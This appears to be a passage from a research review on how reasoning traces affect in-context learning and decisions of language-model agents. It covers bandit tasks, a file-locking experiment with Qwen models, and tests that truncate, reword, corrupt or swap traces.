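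All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to current ones. Newer models have shown a gap in the same direction, but only under some conditions. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) tested models on text versions of Raven's matrices, in which the model infers the rules of a three-by-three pattern and supplies the missing cell. Where the models allowed it, they ran the test with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning off raised accuracy when the model had to pick from eight options, but the results were mixed when it had to write the answer itself. They suggest that the wrong options interfere with long reasoning traces. If so, some of the harm from reasoning comes from the answer format and has little to do with learning the rule.

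### Learning from rewards

In all of these tests the experimenter chooses the examples, whereas an agent that learns from rewards has to collect its own evidence. Researchers usually study this with bandit problems, the slot-machine tasks that the recurrent networks of 2016 learned on. Each option, or arm, gives a different average reward. The agent sees only the rewards of the arms it chooses, so it has to balance exploring arms it knows little about against exploiting the best one so far.

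Early language models were bad at learning from rewards. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on five-armed bandit problems, in which one arm paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. In more than 60% of runs with a basic prompt that allowed no reasoning, GPT-4 chose the best arm only a few times and then never chose it again.

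The researchers varied five features of the prompt, giving 32 designs, but tested just some of them on GPT-4 because of the cost. Only one setup explored well, and it combined GPT-4 with a reasoning trace, a hint to explore, and a history already summarized as the number of pulls and average reward for each arm. The same setup with a raw list of past rewards failed. Reasoning was therefore not enough by itself, and in the successful setup the experimenters did part of the learning for the model by averaging past rewards.

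Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured the effect of the trace more directly. They ran Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on 64 bandit problems with ten arms, for 50 steps each. With reasoning, the smallest model tried 40% of the arms at least once and the two larger ones tried 65%, compared with about 25% for all three without reasoning. Even with reasoning, the models tried almost no new arms after the first ten steps, because they settled on the best of those they had already tried.

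A model that tries a quarter of the arms, chosen without regard to which is best, has a 25% chance of trying the best one. It cannot exploit an arm it has never tried, however well it learns from its data. The models without a trace also had data on fewer arms.

Harris and Slivkins (2025) removed that difference in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* by giving models a fixed record of past rewards and asking only for the best next action. In one version, the best action depended on two numbers that changed every round, and the researchers condensed a record of 4,000 rounds to fit in the prompt. GPT-4 chose correctly about 80% to 90% of the time without reasoning and about 60% to 85% with it.

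So prompted reasoning made GPT-4 somewhat worse at using evidence it already had, much as it did on the rule-learning datasets, but reasoning helped the Gemma models in a task where they had to gather the evidence. When Schmied and colleagues made their agents try every arm at the start, the 27-billion-parameter model came close to UCB, a standard algorithm that picks the arm with the highest average reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. This result further supports the division between using evidence and gathering it. The trace may have mattered more for exploration than for learning from rewards, although this compares different models on different tasks.

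Newer models' trained reasoning also helps with exploitation. Harris and Slivkins tested models on simpler puzzles with five arms and a raw record of rewards. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, always identified the arm with the highest average reward, while GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 often failed.

### Reasoning on and off during training

A model may do badly without a reasoning trace because nobody trained it to act without one. Schmied and colleagues tested this by training the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with and without a trace on ten-armed bandits. They measured regret, the reward an agent loses by not always choosing the best arm.

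The first method was reinforcement learning on the rewards of the bandit problems. When the model reasoned in a trace, training lowered its regret and raised the share of arms it tried by 12 percentage points after 30,000 updates, though the share had dipped at 10,000. Without a trace, the trained model barely matched the untrained model that used one.

In their second method, imitation, they recorded 32,000 runs of UCB and trained the model to copy its choices, either with written reasoning or with the actions alone. Both versions closely matched UCB's regret, so a network of the same size could explore well without a reasoning trace if it was trained on examples of good exploration.

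The second result shows that good exploration on this task does not require reasoning in text, although the first result alone would suggest that it does. Reinforcement learning can only reward behaviour that the model already produces some of the time, and a model that immediately settles on a few arms rarely explores well. With a trace, the model produces a wider range of behaviour that training can strengthen. On this reading, which fits both results, the trace helped the model learn to explore well but was not necessary once it had learned.

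A model can also work through the right algorithm in its trace and then choose a different action, so the trace alone can mislead a reader about how the model chooses. Schmied and colleagues asked the 27-billion-parameter model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the value of each arm and act on the result. It identified the right arm in 87% of its traces. But even after a correct calculation, it chose the best arm it had already tried 58% of the time and the arm with the highest calculated value only 21% of the time.

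### Agents that reason and still fail to adapt

More recent agents usually reason by default, and some still adapt poorly when their environment changes. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapted a psychological test in which the rule for sorting cards changes without warning. The agents scheduled meetings using several groups of tools that did the same job, but only one group worked at any time. Over 90 turns, the working group changed silently after turns 15, 40 and 65, except in control runs. The models ran at medium reasoning effort where that setting was available.

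Their behaviour usually settled within a few turns of a change and then stayed the same for the rest of that phase, whether or not it was right. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept calling tools that had stopped working two phases earlier. In its trace, it noted that every call had failed, then went straight to drafting the email without suggesting another group.

Ye then added an instruction to keep using whatever had just worked and to switch groups as soon as it failed. The score multiplies the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change, so it is high only if the agent adapts every time. With the instruction, GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74, while two weaker models hardly improved. GPT-5.5's initial problem was less severe than its low score suggests, because it often called the working tools along with the others and so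 still finished most tasks. The two stronger models could follow the switching rule, but their own reasoning had not led them to it. Every run had reasoning on, so the experiment does not show whether they would have adapted better or worse without it.

The names of the options can also outweigh the rewards. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) gave reasoning models three arms whose rewards never varied, so one pull of each was enough to find the best. When the arms had random strings for names, Qwen3-32B's regret was 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as UCB's 0.15. When the best arm was labelled "Highest Reward", regret was zero because the model chose it immediately, without needing to learn from the rewards. When the worst arm had that label, regret rose to 0.79.

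In a comparison of reasoning on and off, both conditions may score well without any learning if the names give away the answer. If the names are misleading, a difference between the conditions may reflect how strongly each relies on prior associations. Random names, like the shuffled letters in FrozenLake-Obscure, avoid both problems.

### Reasoning that harms interactive agents

Reasoning can hurt agents that deal with people more than it helps them. In *Thinking Makes LLM Agents Introverted*, Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested agents that handled shop returns, changed airline bookings or operated a phone for a simulated user. Requiring the agents to call a "thinking" function before every reply or tool call lowered their scores in 17 of 18 comparisons, which covered six models in each of three settings.

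Some of the losses were large. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from completing 58% of the airline tasks to 20%. Other losses could easily be noise. GPT-5 fell from 50% to 42% on the airline tasks, but there were only 50 of them, so the difference is four tasks. Three of the six models lost less than half a point on the phone tasks. The only improvement was 3.8 points, by DeepSeek-V3.1 on the airline tasks.

The transcripts suggest a cause. With mandatory thinking, most of the models wrote shorter replies and told the user less about what they had found. DeepSeek-V3.1's long replies, for example, fell from 1.24 per task to 0.40. A user who isn't told about an alternative flight can't choose it, so the agent misses information it would otherwise have received. When Li and colleagues told agents to share more of what they knew, performance improved across several model families.

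The added thinking step reduced task success, but the experiment did not compare early and late performance, so it cannot show whether adaptation also declined. Because the step was added to models such as GPT-5 that can already reason on their own, the experiment measures the effect of extra, compulsory reasoning. It does show that a reasoning trace can change what an agent learns by changing what other people tell it.

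### What an on/off comparison changes

Switching reasoning off removes both the content of the trace and the forward passes that would have produced it. Schmied and colleagues normally let their models write up to 256 tokens before each action, which takes up to 256 additional passes. In their training runs, a lower limit hurt performance, while a limit of 512 tokens brought the 2-billion-parameter model up to the level of the trained 9-billion-parameter one. These differences could come from the content or the computation, because a longer trace allows more of both.

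Meaningless text of the same length as the reasoning trace is a better control, but producing it can also take up capacity. A model reciting a sonnet has to use its forward passes to recall the next line, so it may have less capacity left for the problem than if it were writing a row of dots. If accuracy falls, the text may have interfered with the learning rather than just failed to help.

Turning reasoning on or off also changes the output format. A long trace can use up the output limit before the model gives an answer, so Haznitrama and colleagues turned reasoning off for Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast in their main matrix tests. In bandit experiments, formatting errors can look like exploration. Schmied and colleagues' software pulled an arm at random when it could not find a valid action in the model's output, so a condition that produced more errors would also have tried more arms.

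The models' training also affects the comparison. A model trained mostly to reason before it acts has had little practice at acting immediately, so its score without a trace may reflect its unfamiliarity with the situation. In the Gemma experiments, which used the same architecture and the same kind of task, the model without a trace was far behind UCB after reinforcement learning but level with it after imitation. A drop in performance when reasoning is off therefore applies to the particular weights tested, and different training could remove it without the model having to write a trace.

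## An agent experiment that separates writing reasoning from keeping it

Reasoning can help an agent when it writes the text, and again on later turns if the text stays in its prompt. Switching reasoning off removes both benefits at once. Mouseli and Moayedi measured these benefits separately in a small task where the agent always has the complete event history, even when its reasoning is removed.

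### The file-locking task

The agent manages four files, three logs and report.txt, by typing one command per turn. Each file sits in one of two folders, /logs or /archive, and is either locked or unlocked. The agent has to move every unlocked log into /archive without touching a locked file, and leave report.txt locked at the end. An episode lasts at most eight turns.

The first message lists each file as locked or unlocked. After the second, fourth and sixth commands in an episode, an automatic job picks a file at random and toggles its lock. The next message includes the file's name but not its new lock state.

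The agent can still work out the value. Suppose beta.log starts locked, and the job toggles it after the second command and again after the sixth. The file is unlocked after the first toggle and locked again after the next. An even number of toggles since the last known value leaves a lock as it was, and an odd number reverses it. The agent can also spend a turn checking a file. Mouseli and Moayedi wrote a program that replays each history by these rules, and it recovered every lock. No information is missing, so an agent's mistakes come from how it uses the history.

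The experiment used Qwen3-8B and the newer Qwen3.5-9B, two open-weight models from Alibaba that can either reason first or answer directly with the same weights. For direct answering, the software inserts an empty thought block before the command. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training on examples with these empty blocks, so direct answering was not new to Qwen3-8B, although its training may have included few tasks like this one.

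The researchers also varied how much of each earlier turn stayed in the prompt. The agent saw either its past commands alone, the replies containing those commands and often a short note, or those replies plus its earlier reasoning.

### The two effects

The main measure counts attempts to move or delete a file that is in /logs, since these would succeed if the file were unlocked. The violation rate is the share of these attempts that the agent aims at a locked file. Two differences then separate writing from keeping:

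- effect of generating reasoning = rate with direct answering − rate with reasoning, when only commands stay in the prompt
- effect of retaining reasoning = rate when only commands stay − rate when everything stays, for an agent that reasons at every turn

Mouseli and Moayedi ran 500 episodes per condition with Qwen3-8B and 300 with Qwen3.5-9B, using the same starting states in each condition.

| Current reasoning | Kept from earlier turns | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
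|---|---|---|---|
| No | Commands | 22.8% (130 of 570) | 15.2% (72 of 474) |
| Yes | Commands | 1.9% (14 of 737) | 4.8% (20 of 415) |
| Yes | Commands and replies | 2.3% (17 of 740) | 3.7% (14 of 382) |
| Yes | Everything | 1.4% (10 of 696) | 3.4% (13 of 379) |

For Qwen3-8B, generating reasoning lowered the rate by 20.9 percentage points. Retaining the reasoning lowered it by 0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. With 95% confidence, the retention effect was at most 7.6% of the generation effect. Generation also had the larger effect for Qwen3.5-9B, but the upper bound there was 44%, so retention could matter much more for that model.

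The reasoning agents committed fewer violations even though they did more of the task. With only commands kept, Qwen3-8B archived 1.43 logs per episode when it reasoned and 0.82 when it did not. It completed the whole task without breaking a rule in 76% of episodes with reasoning and 44% without. Reasoning also lowered the violation rate in every other Qwen3 model tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, by between 11.5 and 26.4 percentage points.

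No agent broke the rule before the first toggle. After it, the direct agents broke the rule increasingly often as the episode went on, while the reasoning agents' violation rate stayed low. The conditions start level and separate later, as in case B of the invented figures. The resemblance is only partial, because an agent that reads every lock in its first message has no room to improve and can at best keep up with the changes.

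Most of the direct agents' errors occurred when the history already stated the current value, so the agents had no toggles to work out. Qwen3-8B committed 112 violations at log files when it answered directly, and in 106 of them the last value written in the history was "locked", with no toggle since. Most of the 20.9 points must therefore come from something other than tracking changes, such as connecting what the agent has read to what the task allows.

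### When keeping the reasoning helps

Keeping earlier reasoning had a small effect partly because the agent had the complete event history and could work out every conclusion again. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) reports that earlier reasoning matters most while it is the only place that holds a conclusion the agent needs. Qwen3-8B seems to have worked out its conclusions again when its earlier reasoning was removed, since it then wrote about 8,300 characters of reasoning per turn, compared with about 3,600 when the reasoning was kept, with similar violation rates.

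In longer episodes, working everything out again was less reliable. With sixteen turns and seven toggles, Qwen3-8B's violation rate was 28.5% without reasoning, 4.6% with reasoning when only commands stayed in the prompt, and 1.7% when everything stayed. Keeping the replies but not the reasoning did not help (4.8%). Keeping the reasoning lowered the rate by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.6 to 5.1).

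Keeping the reasoning also looks more valuable when measured by the rate of complete success. In the eight-turn episodes, it raised Qwen3.5-9B's rate from 53% to 65%, largely because the agent more often left report.txt locked. It made no clear difference to Qwen3-8B's rate.

Results on other tasks are mixed. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that keeping earlier reasoning improved Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B by about 3 to 5% on conversations that require tools. In live reruns reported in *Think or Remember* (Wisznia, Groba Alonso and colleagues, 2026), dropping earlier reasoning lowered four models' scores on a question-answering test by 9 to 23 points, but increased the number of tasks another model solved in a simulated science environment from 3 to 20 out of 88.

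The format of the retained reasoning may have made it less useful in the file-locking task. Qwen advises developers to leave past thinking out of multi-turn conversations, and its chat template removes it. Mouseli and Moayedi got around this by writing the old reasoning into the prompt as plain text between markers, a format that may never have appeared in the models' training data. The template does keep reasoning during a chain of tool calls, as Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) explains, but this experiment sent observations as user messages rather than tool results.

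Format caused a more serious problem in a further run without any chat template, where deleting Qwen3-8B's old reasoning mostly stopped it from writing new reasoning. The model wrote fewer than 20 characters of reasoning in 87% of turns when its history showed only commands, against 13% when its history showed reasoning. Keeping the reasoning lowered the violation rate from 17.7% to 7.6%, but this comparison again measured the effect of current reasoning rather than memory.

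### Notes for an agent that does not reason

A direct agent writes no reasoning, so it has none to keep. To give it some, Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 decisions per model from episodes in which the agent had reasoned and kept all of its reasoning. They rebuilt the prompt for each decision with different amounts of that earlier reasoning, left the observations and past commands unchanged, and asked for the next command.

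| Model | Current reasoning | Commands kept | Replies kept too | Everything kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 21 | 6 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | No | 39 | 4 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Yes | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Each entry is the number of violations in 400 decisions. Notes reduced the direct agents' violations almost to the level of the reasoning agents, and the short notes in the replies were enough for nearly all of this reduction. When the researchers repeated one of these conditions, they counted 18 violations instead of 21, so differences between single-digit entries mean little.

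The notes worked partly by making one agent less likely to act. Without reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B made 24 correct moves of log files when everything was kept and 40 when it saw only its commands. When it saw only its commands but reasoned before acting, it made 67. In contrast, Qwen3-8B's correct moves rose from 30 to 42 when it could read its earlier text.

The researchers then reduced the notes to one type of sentence at a time. When the notes kept only sentences that stated a lock and no action, there were 14 violations for Qwen3-8B and 24 for Qwen3.5-9B. When they kept only sentences that mentioned both a lock and an action, such as a plan to move the file, there were 9 and 8. The difference is clear only for Qwen3.5-9B, but both results suggest that a note helps more when it includes what to do.

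### Notes that go out of date

A note records whether a file was locked when the note was written, so a later toggle can make it wrong. To test how agents respond, Mouseli and Moayedi selected 150 histories per model in which an earlier note correctly recorded whether a file was locked. They completed each history twice, once unchanged and once with a new announcement that the job had toggled that file's lock. The toggle locked the file in half of the histories, so the agent should stop moving it, and unlocked it in the other half, so moving it became useful.

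The table shows the number of histories, out of 75, in which the agent moved the file. Counts without the toggle come first, followed by counts with it. The replies, including the notes, stayed in the prompt.

| Model | Current reasoning | Toggle locks the file | Toggle unlocks the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 36 → 31 | 3 → 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 52 → 21 | 0 → 19 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | No | 33 → 17 | 0 → 0 |
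| Qwen3.5-9B | Yes | 40 → 1 | 0 → 8 |

The researchers averaged the changes to get an update sensitivity, which is 1 if the agent always changes its behaviour to fit the new lock and 0 if it shows no net response. Current reasoning raised it from 0.07 to 0.33 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.11 to 0.31 for Qwen3.5-9B.

When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning at the current step, an outdated note could be worse than none. It moved the newly locked file in 31 histories when it had its notes, but in only 10 when it saw just its commands.

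The two models reached similar sensitivities in different ways. An agent that avoided any file it had just seen toggled would do well when the toggle locked the file and fail when the toggle unlocked it. Qwen3.5-9B came close to this pattern, although in 36 of the 75 histories it checked the newly locked file, which was a sensible response to the uncertainty. Qwen3-8B changed its behaviour in both directions, which avoidance alone cannot explain.

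When it reasoned, Qwen3-8B still moved the newly locked file in 21 histories, all of which contained an earlier toggle of the same file. In its traces, the model seemed to merge the two events. The researchers therefore labelled every announcement with the command it followed and added a sentence saying that each line reported a separate event. In a rerun of both versions, the new wording cut these unsafe moves from 26 to 13 when the model reasoned, but had no clear effect when it answered directly. So Qwen3-8B probably merged the events while reasoning, and rarely did so when it answered directly.

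### Different text before the same decision

Mouseli and Moayedi also ran a fixed-history test. They saved 400 prompts per model from episodes with reasoning and had the model complete each prompt after five kinds of text.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B violations | Qwen3.5-9B violations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 attempts (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| Dots, as many as the model's reasoning had tokens | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
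| Reasoning the model wrote for another episode | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| A correct table of every lock and location | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The model's own reasoning for this prompt | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

Only the model's own reasoning gave the full benefit. Dots changed almost nothing, so giving these models extra positions to compute at was not enough. Larger models can benefit more from filler. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found in *Reading Between the Dots* that filler raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations. Their prompts also included worked examples with filler, which the file-locking agents did not have.

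Reasoning from another episode was fluent and concerned the same task, but it described different locks. It made Qwen3-8B attempt fewer moves, and most of those were violations. Fluent reasoning about the right task but the wrong locks therefore gave no benefit per attempt.

The result with the state table is more surprising, because the table contained everything the agent would otherwise have had to work out. The models could read it, since they almost always favoured the right answer when asked about a lock. But the table also changed what they did. Qwen3-8B made 18 file checks instead of 155 and issued 148 move commands instead of 79. It often moved files that the table listed as locked, so violations rose from 21 to 32 even though the rate per attempt fell.

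The table made checking unnecessary, but it did not include the step from "this file is locked" to "leave it alone". A trace usually contains that step, and the notes that included actions had helped more than those that gave only locks. The table also came after an empty thought block, which is unusual, so another layout might have worked better.

These completions used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Qwen warns against using greedy decoding in thinking mode because it can cause endless repetition. About a quarter of Qwen3-8B's traces reached the limit of 3,000 tokens, and many of those ended in a loop. Doubling the limit gave 4 violations instead of 3, so the cut-off did not produce the result.

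### Swapping the trace

If an agent acts on the contents of its trace, a trace written for a different situation should mislead it. Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of histories that differed only in the starting lock of one log file, which nothing later in the history mentioned. They had the model reason about each version separately, then swapped the traces.

Neither model moved the locked file when it had its own trace. With the trace written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104, almost the same counts as when the file was unlocked (45 and 41). When the researchers kept the trace fixed and changed only the history, the decision to move the file changed in at most two pairs.

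The constructed temporal-difference network described earlier recovered from false trace entries because it used the event history at every step. In this experiment, the agent had to act as soon as the supplied trace ended, so it could not write a correction. The result shows how strongly a finished trace controls the next action, but not whether the model would have detected the conflict if it had kept reasoning.

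A narrower edit had much less effect. The researchers reversed only the explicit statements about the file's lock in the model's own trace, such as "beta.log is locked". This changed whether the agent moved the file in only one pair. In one edited trace, alpha.log was described as unlocked but the plan not to touch it remained, and the agent followed the plan. If the researchers had made only this kind of edit, the results would have suggested that the action hardly depended on the trace.

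### The swap after a toggle

In those pairs, the model could read the current lock directly from the first message. A second set of pairs added one toggle, so the correct value was the opposite of the one in that message. The entries below give the number of pairs in which the agent moved the file, out of 122 for Qwen3-8B and 303 for Qwen3.5-9B.

| Reasoning supplied | Qwen3-8B, file now locked | Qwen3-8B, file now unlocked | Qwen3.5-9B, file now locked | Qwen3.5-9B, file now unlocked |
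|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 4 | 98 | 13 |
| Its own | 4 | 37 | 7 | 12 |
| Written for the other version | 39 | 4 | 12 | 7 |

Without a trace, both models moved the file more often when it was locked than when it was unlocked, because the locked file's initial value was "unlocked". Qwen3-8B's own reasoning corrected this pattern, and swapping the trace reversed it again. This is the study's strongest evidence that a trace can carry the result of an update through to the action, because the correct value was not written anywhere in the history.

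Reasoning affected Qwen3.5-9B differently. It cut unsafe moves from 98 to 7 but did not increase correct moves or make the model check the file more often, and swapping the traces changed little. The simplest explanation is that reasoning led the model to leave the file alone in both versions, which requires no knowledge of the lock. The model does act on its traces when they contain the answer. In matching pairs without a toggle, a swapped trace led it to move the locked file 155 times out of 303. After a toggle, its own traces apparently did not contain a reliable answer. They were also much shorter, with a median of 162 tokens against 1,717 for Qwen3-8B in the fixed-history test, though no experiment tested whether length was the cause.

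### Looking for the lock without a trace

A direct agent might represent the new lock in its activations but fail to use that information. To check for this, the researchers asked the models whether each file was locked and compared the probabilities of the two answers. They scored the models by the chance that a locked file ranks above an unlocked one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Last written value | Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | Qwen3-8B, own reasoning | Qwen3.5-9B, no reasoning | Qwen3.5-9B, own reasoning |
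|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still correct | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Outdated after an odd number of toggles | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B's answers followed the outdated value, which put them well below chance. Classifiers trained on its activations averaged 0.54 to 0.61 on the outdated cases, only slightly better than guessing, compared with about 0.9 when the written value was current. These classifiers can detect only information stored linearly, so they could have missed a more complicated record of the new lock.

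The researchers also used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the network into another to see which ones affect the output. They patched between two histories that differed in one lock. In Qwen3-8B's middle layers, activations at the later positions of the history accounted for up to 57% of the difference in the direct action but at most 19% of the difference in the answer about the lock. The answer depended mainly on activations at the words of the question. A model's answer about a lock is therefore a poor guide to what it will do with the file.

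### From tracking a lock to learning a rule

The system prompt explains the commands and the goal, and the meaning of a toggle never changes, so the agent only has to apply known rules to new events. In FrozenLake-Obscure, by contrast, an agent has to discover what the letters mean, and in a bandit problem it has to find the best arm from its rewards. The file-locking agent receives no rewards in its context, and the experiment does not test whether its policy improves with experience.

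The task does involve revising an earlier conclusion when new evidence arrives, which any learning algorithm must be able to do. The results from the outdated notes and from the swaps after a toggle both indicate that Qwen3-8B does much of this revision in its current reasoning. They do not establish that an agent would need a trace to form a hypothesis about an unknown rule, or to shift towards actions that have succeeded.

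The task also doesn't seem to need a trace in principle. An eight-turn episode contains three toggles, and Qwen3-8B's 36 layers should be more than enough to reverse a value three times in a single forward pass. The direct agent's errors more likely reflect what its training taught it to do without writing. Different training might correct them, just as imitation taught the Gemma model to explore without a trace.

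Mouseli and Moayedi also point out that their main comparison does not equalise computation, and the dots match only the number of tokens. The swaps compare traces of the same kind, so they show that the content affects the action. They do not show how the model reached that content, since it could have worked out a lock in its activations just before writing it down.

Both models come from the same developer and have fewer than ten billion parameters. Writing reasoning prevents violations in both, but there is clear evidence only for Qwen3-8B that the trace carries an updated lock to the action.

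## Truncating, rewording, corrupting and swapping the trace before one decision

The file-locking experiment swapped the agent's reasoning before a single command and recorded what the agent did next. Other researchers have made similar changes to the reasoning of larger models, mostly on exam questions, mazes and simulated household tasks. None of these studies compares early and late performance within one context, so they measure what a decision depends on, not how much a model adapts. They are still relevant to adaptation, because a learning algorithm can run in the trace only if the model uses the text it has just written.

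| Operation | What a changed answer suggests | What an unchanged answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | The missing text contributed, or the cut stopped the model from answering properly | The model may have needed the part that remains, or none of the trace |
| Paraphrase | The exact wording carried information, or the rewording lost some of the meaning | The model may use the meaning of the trace, or ignore the trace |
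| Corruption of a step | The model used that step | The model may have repaired the error, or found the same information elsewhere |
| Trace swap | The content of the trace steers the decision | The model may have ignored the trace, or both traces may favour the same answer |

### Truncation

In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) cut traces at every tenth of their length and made the model choose an answer immediately. They tested three Qwen3 models and two of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, the models scored between 31% and 42% with no trace and between 49% and 73% with the full one. Scores rose most steeply over the last 40% of the trace.

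Some of this gain might have come from the extra token positions. To check, the researchers replaced each partial trace with random tokens of the same length. With the random tokens, accuracy stayed within about 4 percentage points of the score without reasoning, while the real partial traces raised it by 18 to 33 points. So most of the improvement came from the content of the traces.

The averages don't show that on GPQA Diamond, 7% to 11% of answers were right without reasoning but wrong after the full trace. Qwen3-8B also did worse with its full trace than with 90% of it. In 27% of its traces, it had put its answer in a formatted box, which biased the forced choice towards option A. If the traces had not also been tested at intermediate cuts, this formatting fault could have been mistaken for a reasoning failure.

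Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) found much larger losses in *Broken Chains*. They measured how many tokens four commercial models used on mathematics problems, then limited the models to between 10% and 70% of that number. At half its usual length, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 17% with a reasoning trace and 53% when told to answer directly. Gemini 3 Flash scored 17% with a trace at a tenth of its usual length, compared with 67% without one. Grok 4.1 was far less sensitive and scored 83% with a trace at that limit.

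Su and colleagues suggest that incomplete reasoning misleads a model, for example by leaving it with a premise but no conclusion. The models may also have run out of tokens before answering, since the study describes no step that forced an answer. When Gemini had to reason in natural-language comments, it scored 0% with its reasoning limited to either 30% or 50% of the usual length. Missing answers would explain a zero more easily than misleading text, given how often the model was right with no reasoning.

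Reasoning models often give no answer when they work under a limit. *Recursive Agentic Reasoning* (2026) reports that missing answers were the main failure in its baseline runs, at 34.5% on one hard benchmark and 36.1% on another. Ballon and colleagues avoided this problem by making the models choose an answer at every cut, and accuracy rose steadily as the models received more of the trace. The two studies used different models and tasks, but the contrast is a reason to doubt that partial reasoning alone caused the collapse in *Broken Chains*.

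A model whose trace is cut short can also do the missing reasoning in its answer. *OS-Pruner* (2026), which studies when to stop a trace early, found that two 7-billion-parameter models did this when the cut came very early. In one example with an uncut trace, a model used the trace to recall how to multiply polynomials and did the multiplication in the answer. If a model stays accurate after truncation, an experimenter therefore has to check that the answer contains no new reasoning.

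For an agent that learns from feedback, the position of the cut matters as much as its length. A trace might first interpret the last result ("A moved me left") and then plan a route. Cutting between the two would remove the plan but keep the interpretation. A cut at a fixed percentage of the trace could fall before or after that boundary, so a drop in performance would not show which part the agent needed.

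### Wording and word order

Paraphrasing the trace tests whether a model stores information in features a human reader would not notice, such as the choice between two synonyms. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found little sign of this. On nearly all of their tasks, accuracy with a reworded trace closely matched accuracy with the original, whether they gave the model a short opening or most of the reasoning.

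That result doesn't establish that the model used the trace's meaning either, because rewording also wouldn't affect a model that ignored its trace. A paraphrase test is informative only alongside another test, such as truncation or a swap, in which removing or changing the content affects the decision. The 2023 model also predates the long traces that reinforcement learning now produces. That training often rewards only the final answer, so a model can come to use words in ways that differ from their ordinary meaning.

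Ballon and colleagues kept every token of the partial trace but shuffled the order, which destroys most of the meaning. The shuffled traces raised accuracy by between 0.3 and 10.8 points over no reasoning, compared with 18 to 33 points for the originals. Most of the benefit therefore depends on order, but some comes from the words alone, perhaps because a shuffled trace still mentions the right option or concept more often than the others.

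Rewording an agent's trace requires more care, because the trace may contain names that must not change. A paraphrase that turned "beta.log is locked" into "the second log is protected" could cause an error even if the agent relied only on meaning. If the paraphrase keeps the names, a learning algorithm that works through meaning should still work.

### Damage to a single step

A more local test damages one step and leaves the rest of the trace in place. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, chose which steps to damage by estimating, after each step, how strongly the model already favoured the correct answer. They made this estimate with the logit lens, which converts a network's intermediate activations into probabilities for the next token. At many steps the estimate had stopped changing although the model kept writing. They checked 314 problems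 with such steps, and the favoured answer never changed during any of those steps.

They then replaced the text of one apparently idle step with text of the same length from another problem, kept everything else, and asked for a short answer. Over 1,733 problems, this changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Replacing a nearby step lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, and replacing a random one lowered it by 2.1. The effect depended on the task. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles in which each inference relies on earlier ones, replacing an apparently idle step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

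Li and colleagues conclude that the model ignored those steps, but the experiment supports only the narrower claim that the final answer did not need them once the rest of the trace was present. The model had already written the later steps from the undamaged version, so they could still contain its results. Suppose the scalar network from the earlier example has written 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and an experimenter then changes 1.5 to −2. The next value stays the same because the network reads only the latest entry, 1.875, even though it needed 1.5 to write 1.75.

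The same redundancy could explain why damaging a random step lowered the score by only about 2 points. Lanham and colleagues made the model rewrite everything after the damaged step, which removes the redundancy but lets the model correct the error. Each version of the test can therefore miss a step that the model used.

Ballon and colleagues gave a stronger model partial traces that had led a weaker model to a wrong answer. The stronger model often recovered when it could continue reasoning, but often repeated the weaker model's mistake when it had to answer at once. As with the scalar network, a model that recovers during further reasoning may still rely heavily on the text.

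Li and colleagues also cut traces at the apparently idle steps. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher than after a cut at a random step, but only 2.8 points higher than after a cut one or two steps away. Even the smaller figure may be too high, because they cut at the step where the model's internal probability of the correct answer was greatest, which itself favours a correct answer. On the mathematics and science questions, where the model has more to compute, cutting at that step rather than a neighbouring one made no difference.

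### Reasoning from another decision

Swapping in a whole trace removes the redundancy because none of the original reasoning is left. On exam questions, this doesn't help the model and can lower its accuracy. When Ballon and colleagues supplied partial traces from other questions, accuracy ranged from 3 points above the score without reasoning to 18 points below it.

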